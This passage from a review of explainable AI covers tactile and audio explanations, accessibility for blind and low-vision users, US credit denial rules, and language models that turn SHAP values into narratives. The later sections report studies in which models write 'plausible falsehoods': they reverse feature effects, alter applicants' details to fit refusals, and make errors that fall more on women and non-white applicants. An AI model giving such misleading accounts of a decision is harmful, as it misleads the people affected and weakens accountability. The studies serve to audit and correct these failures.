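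Participants liked seeing time and cost as bricks. But some thought they were filtering recipes with a search tool, and did not realise that the bricks explained a decision the AI had already made. The researchers added a picture of an Amazon Alexa device to show that the recommendation came from somewhere else. The puck was harder to understand than the bricks.

The confusion is a difficulty for the framework because Colley and colleagues regard the close link between input and output as a strength of physical objects. If the same brick can both set a value and explain it, people need a way to tell which it is doing. A bar chart on a screen rarely has this problem because few people try to use the bars as input.

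Both mock-ups also handled only two factors. The puck moves in two directions, so the loan model with nine inputs would need several surfaces or some way of choosing which two inputs to explore. Väänänen and colleagues found that people used the objects slowly, and suggest that this may lead to deeper thought and better understanding. However, the published summary describes what participants said and did but no test of their understanding. The researchers also accept that the slow pace makes such objects a poor choice when people need an answer quickly.

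In related work by another group, *Graspable AI* (Ghajargar, Bardzell and colleagues, 2022) proposed a session at a conference on physical interfaces to explore how the shape and feel of objects might explain AI. The paper argues that people prefer different forms and that physical objects could serve a wider range of users, but it also states that researchers do not yet understand how touch can support explanations. According to the event's web page, TEI's *Graspable AI*, the three-hour session took place online.

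Klumbytė and Draude (2025) take a more philosophical view in *Matters of Explanation*. They argue that understanding develops as people handle materials and respond to them with their bodies, so an explanation is more than a message to deliver. Their two examples are an artwork about how AI feels to people and a paper prototype of a pinball machine from a workshop on explaining large language models. A pinball machine could plausibly show that the same start can lead to different outputs, since a ball rarely takes the same path twice. Explaining why a model gave a particular answer to a particular question this way would be much harder.

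This approach is hard to evaluate. If understanding means having a feel for how AI works, a quiz about feature importance is the wrong test. But without some test, no one can tell whether the pinball machine teaches people more than a two-minute video would. The artwork and the prototype are best seen as suggestions for what to build. The Lego study is best seen as a first look at what goes wrong.

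### Users who cannot see the graphic

Most explanation techniques rely on heatmaps or graphs, which blind people can't see. In 2024, Chukwunonso Nwokoye and colleagues reviewed the research on accessible explainable AI, focusing on people with sight loss, and found little of it. They call for explanations through sound and touch, and for graphics that suit people with low vision.

How much of an explanation a blind user loses depends on the type of data. For a table, the loss is avoidable because the system already has the numbers and column names. A screen reader, which reads a page aloud, can speak the SHAP values in the loan example, and a braille display can present them by touch. But if the designers choose to show the values only as an image of a bar chart, the screen reader may have nothing to read, leaving a blind applicant without an explanation.

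Although written explanations are classed as visual, they can be converted to speech or braille without changing their content, so they also reach people who cannot see the text. Screen-reader users can pause, repeat a sentence or jump to the next heading, and experienced users often listen much faster than people normally talk. The objections that speech is slow and hard to review apply more to a voice assistant that reads a paragraph once and stops.

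Images are harder to explain to people who can't see them. A sentence such as "the model relied on the upper left of the mole" is little use to someone who can't see the mole. A raised print could outline the image and mark the important region with a different texture, but making one takes special equipment, and a person can't feel the whole picture at once. A blind user also can't check a written explanation against the photograph. In the skin experiment, text led sighted people to accept wrong diagnoses even with the photograph in front of them. A system that describes images to blind people should probably state its uncertainty clearly, because its users have fewer ways to discover a mistake.

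People with low vision can see a heatmap but may have trouble reading it. *See What I Mean* (2025) divides the task into perceiving the colours, understanding what they stand for and working out what they imply about the model. The researchers tested three colour scales with 455 people. Two run from blue to red, and the third, Cividis, is designed to be readable for people with colour blindness. Participants with visual impairments performed about as well as the others but were less confident. Cividis did not close this confidence gap and sometimes widened it.

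Accessible colours may still help, but this suggests that designers can't solve the problem just by choosing a recommended colour scale. They would learn more by testing the interface, including its labels, contrast and zoom, with people who have low vision. Counting correct answers alone would not have shown the difference in confidence.

Physical objects might also help people with disabilities. Väänänen and colleagues suggest tactile interfaces for people with visual impairments and simpler controls for people who have difficulty moving their hands. They got these ideas by asking ChatGPT for suggestions and merging its 29 themes into five. The ideas are reasonable, but the team didn't test them with disabled users. The tower of blocks from the loan example would suit a blind applicant, though a few spoken numbers would convey the same information at almost no cost.

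The experiment with online claims drew its participants from a general online panel, so it is not evidence that audio would serve blind people well. People who depend on a screen reader every day may be much better listeners than the average participant, and more impatient with a synthetic voice that they can't speed up.

### Why sound and touch are rare

Cappuccio and colleagues suggest cost as one of the reasons, and for touch this is convincing. Someone has to build the object, and a physical bar chart that changes with every applicant needs motors. A research team can send a chart to a thousand people online in an afternoon, but for a physical version it would have to post each of them a set of blocks.

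Effort and expense are a weak explanation for the rarity of speech. Robbemond and colleagues produced their audio by running the written explanations through a free program, which anyone with a text explanation could do. Studying speech takes extra effort. Zhang and Lim checked that participants' equipment and hearing were good enough, and still had to exclude 14 of their 175 people for finishing the survey without playing any recordings. Non-speech sound takes even more effort, because the designer has to invent a code, such as a higher tone for a larger contribution, and teach it to users.

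A better reason is that speech is slow and presents one item at a time. This rules out long lists and makes comparisons difficult, and much of explainable AI consists of lists to be compared. But it doesn't explain why there are so few spoken versions of short explanations. A counterfactual such as "you would have got the loan with a lower debt ratio" takes about five seconds to say and has only one fact to remember.

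Sound is also seen as a specialised medium for drivers, blind people or models of audio. Those groups are not small, and the experiment with online claims involved none of them. Speech did well there with people who could have read the same words on a screen. Audio data is the most obvious place to use sound, but even its explanations are usually pictures, so a lack of suitable uses can't be the main obstacle to using it.

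Habit probably explains much of the rest. Researchers publish in papers, which can show a heatmap but can't play a recording. They take their explanation tools from image recognition and run their experiments in web browsers. These habits have little to do with what users need, and they affect touch even more than sound. Habit would also explain why the paper on the experiment with online claims could still describe audio explanations in decision support as unexplored in 2022, even though the experiment needed only a free text-to-speech program and a few hundred online participants.

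## Explanations in products and text written by language models

Lenders in the United States usually explain credit refusals in words, although the decisions often rest on tabular data of the kind that researchers explain with bar charts. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give applicants the specific reasons for a refusal or tell them how to get those reasons. Language models now make it much easier to write reasons for other kinds of decisions too, but the text does not always match the calculation it is supposed to explain.

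### What refused applicants receive

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, issues Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice. The regulation applies whether a loan officer, a simple points system or a neural network made the decision. The sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* include a checklist of 23 possible reasons, such as "length of employment" and "bankruptcy", with a line for anything else. Another form is a letter for lenders that use credit scoring, with the reasons as bullet points. None of the sample denial notices contains a chart, but lenders may design their own notices and could add one to the written reasons.

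For the loan applicant in the earlier example, the lender would probably tick "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". The applicant's income would not appear because it lowered the predicted risk. The SHAP values of 0.22 and 0.12 and the average prediction of 0.30 would not appear either.

The official interpretation of the rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. It must name a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The interpretation sets no limit on the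 number of reasons, but describes more than four as unlikely to help.

Lenders can choose among several methods of picking the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. Another is to compare the applicant with everyone who applied. The two can give different answers, as in this invented points system:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
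|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Length of employment | 30 | 40 | 52 |

The applicant is 15 points short on debts and 10 on employment compared with people who just passed, so debts come first. Employment comes first when the comparison is with all applicants, because the gaps are then 18 points on debts and 22 on employment. If a notice has room for four reasons and there are a dozen factors, the choice of comparison could decide whether a reason appears. SHAP values depend on their starting point in the same way, and putting an explanation into plain words doesn't remove that dependence.

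The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders may not use an algorithm that is too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote warned that explanation methods applied to a finished model only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. The regulator withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's page *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). It withdrew 66 other guidance documents the same day. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawals as not necessarily final.

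The duty to give reasons remained after the withdrawal because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The regulator has since amended Regulation B, effective July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns denial notices.

These notices show that written explanations of tabular data are routine in at least one large industry. Lenders write them to comply with the law, so they are not evidence that applicants understand text better than charts. Even when a lender turns someone down over the telephone, it must by law ask for a name and address so that it can send a written notice.

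Chat assistants also explain themselves mainly in writing. They can display an account of their reasoning and link to web pages that support an answer. A link lets the reader check the claim, but it does not prove that the assistant relied on that page. Software for reading medical scans more often marks a region of the image. Such a mark may be closer to an answer than an explanation, since an outline around a possible tumour shows what the system found but not why it looked suspicious.

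### From SHAP values to a story

A language model can turn a computed explanation into a short account addressed to the person concerned. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used the following steps to explain refusals of credit:

1. A predictive model estimates the probability that the applicant is a bad credit risk.
2. SHAP calculates the contribution of each input, and a program selects the three largest, whether positive or negative.
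3. The program writes a prompt. It contains the three contributions, an explanation of what SHAP values mean, the applicant's details, the average details of accepted applicants, the predicted probability and the threshold for refusal.
4. A language model follows the prompt's instructions on content and style and writes up to 250 words.

In one result, the language model compared the applicant's request for a 48-month loan with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. It could not have done this from the SHAP values alone, because the length of a loan can't be worked out from a contribution of +0.135. Such details make the story concrete, but the language model can also use them to add reasons that didn't come from the SHAP values.

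Van den Bulck and colleagues distinguish such narratives from plain descriptions, which only restate the scores in sentences. A narrative connects the inputs to the decision by cause and effect. This is probably why people find narratives easier to follow, but it also encourages readers to misread SHAP values as causal, even if every number in the text is right.

A language model that accepts images can also work from a finished chart, which is useful when the user has only the chart, for example in a supplier's report. This adds a chance of error, because the model has to infer the values from positions and colours. A company that has the original numbers would do better to supply them.

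A third approach is to give the language model only the applicant's details and the decision, and ask for the reasons. The answer may be just as fluent, but it might cite a short employment history because lenders often consider employment, even if this lender's model didn't use it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) object in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* that such text has no grounding in the logic of the model. When the prompt includes SHAP values, someone can at least compare the text with them.

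GPT-4V worked this way in the skin experiment. Such text can still help people with the task. Truss and colleagues cite a 2026 radiology study by Spitzer and colleagues in which explanations from language models made diagnoses more accurate. A good medical argument may be useful to a doctor even if it poorly describes what the AI computed.

A language model can also make the prediction itself, as a chat assistant does. Dhar and colleagues distinguish systems that write the explanation before the prediction from those that write it afterwards. Only an explanation written first can influence the prediction, but in either case it may not describe the calculation that the model performed.

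### Earlier systems

Researchers had tried most of these approaches by 2025. TalkToModel (2023) lets people ask questions about a predictive model in conversation. It works from the model and its data, so users don't need a chart, but they have to know what to ask. LangXAI (2024) uses a vision-language model to describe explanation graphics in words.

XAIstories (2025) produces narratives from SHAP values and counterfactuals. Van den Bulck and colleagues, including David Martens, who also led the work on XAIstories, report that both lay people and experts preferred the SHAP stories to the original output and found them easier to understand. Truss and colleagues point out that the study measured outcomes such as how convincing people found the stories, but not how well they felt they understood the model or how much they trusted it.

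### Seven charts, with and without generated text

Truss and colleagues designed their experiment to measure those two ratings. In August 2026 they recruited 128 people online and showed each of them seven explanation graphics twice, once alone and once with text written by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the participants saw all seven without text first, and the other half saw all seven with text first.

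Five of the graphics explained models that used tabular data to predict credit risk, heart attacks, demand for rental bikes, risk of death and manufacturing quality. They included a LIME bar chart, a set of partial dependence plots and a SHAP beeswarm plot. Another graphic shaded the words in a biography that had led a model to predict the person's occupation. The last graphic, a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, came from the factory study by Senoner and colleagues, which shares an author with this experiment.

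The language model received each graphic as an image, with information about the model being explained and the task. It wrote a text in six parts: what the AI was for, what kind of graphic this was, how to read it, what it showed in this case, an example or analogy, and what it meant in practice. Participants then rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction.

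The average rating for understanding rose from 3.61 without text to 3.96 with it, a gain of 0.35 points. Trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01, a gain of 0.26 before rounding. Both gains were statistically significant (p < 0.001), and both ratings rose in all seven scenarios, although the rise in trust for the biography was not significant. An earlier run in October 2025, with 63 different people and text written by the older GPT-4o, produced slightly larger gains of 0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust.

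The ratings for understanding rose for 56 percent of participants, stayed the same for 19 percent and fell for 26 percent. The median gain was 0.14 points, equivalent to raising one of the seven ratings by one point. People who seldom used explainable AI tools gained most. However, the sample was unusually experienced, since 59 percent reported using such tools at least weekly.

The gains by type of data look like a ranking:

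| Data type | Scenarios | Gain in perceived understanding | Gain in perceived trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Tables | 5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Text | 1 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

These results do not show that generated text helps most with images. The only image scenario was also the only one with a circuit board or an anomaly heatmap, so any of these could explain its large gain. The differences between data types were also not statistically significant (p = 0.10 for understanding and 0.16 for trust).

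The starting points also differed. Without text, people rated their understanding at about 4.2 for the biography and 3.4 for the circuit board, so the ratings could rise by at most 0.8 and 1.6 points before reaching the top of the scale. The actual gains of 0.19 and 0.53 points were about 23 percent and 32 percent of those maximums, which makes them much closer than they look in points.

### Feeling informed

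The experiment did not measure actual understanding. Participants did not have to identify the most important input, predict the model's next output or notice a wrong prediction. In earlier experiments, people often rated one form of explanation higher but performed better with another, so higher ratings with text could reflect real learning or a false sense of it. Truss and colleagues accept that their results are consistent with either possibility.

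The time people spent is a reason for caution. The circuit board text has nearly 200 words, which would take about 47 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. The median time on that page, including the ratings, was 14.8 seconds, slightly less than without any text. At least half the participants therefore probably did not read the whole text, yet this scenario had the largest gain. They may have picked out the one sentence they needed, such as the explanation that yellow marks the important regions, or they may have been reassured just by seeing a tidy explanation. In the 2025 run, people spent about twice as long on pages with text as on pages without it, so skimming cannot account for the whole effect.

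Some of the text was also close to advertising. The prompt included an instruction to report any accuracy improvements from the original studies. The circuit board text ended with the finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 percent. That figure could increase a reader's trust in the system without improving their understanding of the heatmap. Three of the seven texts contained performance figures, one of them unfavourable. Leaving out those three scenarios reduced the gains only slightly, to 0.33 and 0.22, so the figures were not the main cause of the gains.

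The evidence is weaker for trust than for perceived understanding. Participants who saw both versions could tell which one offered extra help, and may have rated it higher for that reason. Comparing only the first seven graphics each person saw avoids this problem. In that comparison, text still raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points (p = 0.004), but trust was only 0.10 points higher with text, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The comparison uses half the data, so text could still have a real effect on trust.

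Truss and colleagues also examined whether people trusted the predictions more because they felt they understood more. Text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points, and each extra point of perceived understanding went with 0.682 points of trust:

0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.24

This is nearly all of the total gain in trust. But the researchers did not manipulate understanding separately, and a person in a generous mood may rate both understanding and trust higher. If understanding does increase trust, the effect could be harmful as well as beneficial, because a false sense of understanding would increase trust just as much. Text explanations had already led doctors to accept wrong advice in the X-ray experiment.

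The experiment compared a chart alone with a chart plus text. No group saw only the text, so the results cannot show whether people still needed the chart. The text also included facts that the chart lacked, such as what the AI was for, and a human expert might have achieved as much with two sentences and a clearer legend. The researchers compared the generated texts with explanations by experts before using them, so the experiment shows how people respond to text that somebody has checked. A company that generates a new explanation for every customer can't check each one by hand.

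### When the story contradicts the numbers

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how often unchecked text contains errors. They used five language models to explain 400 unfavourable decisions about borrowers, employees, students and law school applicants. They then checked each narrative against the original data for the person's details, the direction in which each of the top three features had pushed the prediction, and the features' order of importance.

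| Language model | Details correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

These rates are per feature, and a narrative has three features. If the errors were independent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get all three directions right in about 96 percent of narratives (0.986³), and GPT-4o mini in only 36 percent (0.712³). Errors tend to cluster, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher. Even so, the smaller models are too unreliable to explain a loan decision without further checks. The most faithful models were also the most expensive, which gives a company that writes millions of letters a reason to choose a cheaper one.

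Misstating the direction of a feature's effect is a serious error because it reverses the explanation. In the loan example, income lowered the predicted risk by 0.05. A language model might write that the applicant's income counted against the application, which sounds reasonable in a refusal letter. The applicant might then look for a better-paid job rather than pay off some debt.

The researchers call such statements plausible falsehoods. In 86 percent of the errors of direction, a favourable feature was presented as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Some errors arose because a feature sounded bad. In the German credit data, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. Others arose from the language model's own assumptions about what should matter. One to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's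 favour, yet GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

Sometimes the prompt contained no good reason for the decision. For a third of the students, the three most important features all pointed towards passing. Two of the models then described strengths as weaknesses, and wrote about past "challenges" to students who had never failed a class. GPT-4o mini also changed some employees' details to fit the decision, telling people with job offers from elsewhere that they had received few.

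A template would not have made these mistakes, because it inserts "raised" or "lowered" according to the sign of the number. If the three largest contributions all favour the student, they cannot explain why the student failed to meet the threshold, and a template would have made this obvious. That is more useful than fluent text that hides the problem, even if the template's wording is clumsy. Dhar and colleagues had warned in 2025 that polished language can create a false sense of understanding and weaken accountability in decisions such as loan refusals.

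### Errors that fall unevenly

Plausible falsehoods affected some groups more than others. Women in the employment data more often had one to five years of experience, a value that GPT-4o mini misread. It gave the correct direction of the most important feature for 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men. There was a similar gap between younger and older employees, and changing only the age in the prompt barely affected it. The language model was responding to experience and other details, so hiding age or sex would not have solved the problem.

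The two most faithful models showed no significant differences of this kind, but their narratives were still unequal in other ways. In 38 percent of its narratives for non-white law school applicants and 12 percent of those for white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated that race and gender had played no part in the decision. Narratives were limited to 250 words, so this statement left less room for the explanation. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 15 percent of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race and 28 percent when it did not.

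Checking only the predictive model or its SHAP values would not reveal these differences. Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend auditing the text separately, and their findings support this. They used another language model to extract the facts from the narratives. A manual check found no mistake in 94 of 100 extractions, so the percentages may be slightly off, but such errors are far too small to explain the differences between the best and worst models.

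### Checking the text automatically

One reply to the faithfulness problem is that a computer can easily find most of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one language model writes the narrative and another extracts from it the rank, direction and value of each feature. The system compares these with the SHAP table. If the narrative gives the wrong direction for a feature, another component sends the first model an instruction to reverse it. Fixed rules can produce this feedback without a language model.

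*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) goes further with a four-layer audit. Part of it is arithmetic. The baseline, the contributions in the text and a remainder must add up to the prediction, and every number in the prose must come from the computed explanation. For the loan applicant, a text that mentioned only debts and missed payments would have to account for the rest:

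0.30 + 0.22 + 0.12 + remainder = 0.59, so the remainder is −0.05

The audit also checks whether the features in the text are the influential ones and whether the recommended action matches the one the evidence implies. The system repairs any text that fails while it is producing examples to train the small model, but only records failures when it evaluates the trained model's own text.

Such checks should catch an altered loan length or a reversed sign. They are less suited to a sentence such as "a long repayment period suggests poor planning", which contains no number and may state the direction of the effect correctly. The SHAP values do not support the claim about planning, but nothing in the table contradicts it. A system could ban reasons that are not in the data, but the text would be duller and the language model would do little more than a good template.

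Another reply is that raw SHAP values have a different weakness, in that they serve people's needs less well. In tests of a clinical system, *NEURON* (2026) reports scores of 0.807 for generated narratives and 0.558 for SHAP on criteria meant to reflect human needs. On the criterion of sense-making, the scores were 0.793 and 0.270. The narratives still covered 94 percent of the "SHAP mass", which appears to mean that the features they mentioned accounted for 94 percent of the total contributions. For the loan applicant, a narrative that mentioned debts and missed payments but not income would cover 0.34 out of 0.39, or 87 percent.

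The comparison's point is fair, since a perfectly accurate table is of little use to a doctor who can't interpret it. But coverage seems to measure whether a narrative mentions a feature, not whether it describes the feature correctly. A narrative that reversed the direction of every feature's effect could still score 100 percent. High coverage and high ratings together would therefore not reveal the plausible falsehoods that Van den Bulck and colleagues found.

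Checking the text against the SHAP table also cannot show whether the SHAP values represent the predictive model correctly. Truss and colleagues treat that as a separate question.

### Added to charts or replacing them?

For people who already work with charts, language models seem to add text to graphics rather than replace them. Truss and colleagues recommend putting short interpretations beside technical graphics, especially graphics that users find hard to read. Dhar and colleagues still suggest a ranked bar chart of SHAP values in their example of a hospital doctor who must judge a patient's risk quickly.

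Text is more likely to replace charts for people who receive a single decision. The narratives for borrowers and students replace SHAP output, which the researchers consider too technical for them. US lenders were explaining decisions in words long before language models could write the letters, so here the models mainly change how detailed and personal the text can be.

It is harder to judge how far either change has gone in practice. Cappuccio and colleagues ended their search in December 2024, and a newer review would miss paragraphs added to charts if, like theirs, it recorded only the main form of each interface.

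Text can't always replace the picture in explanations of image data, because the text often depends on it. For example, the explanation of the circuit board mentions a bright yellow area on the left, which the inspector can see only in the heatmap.
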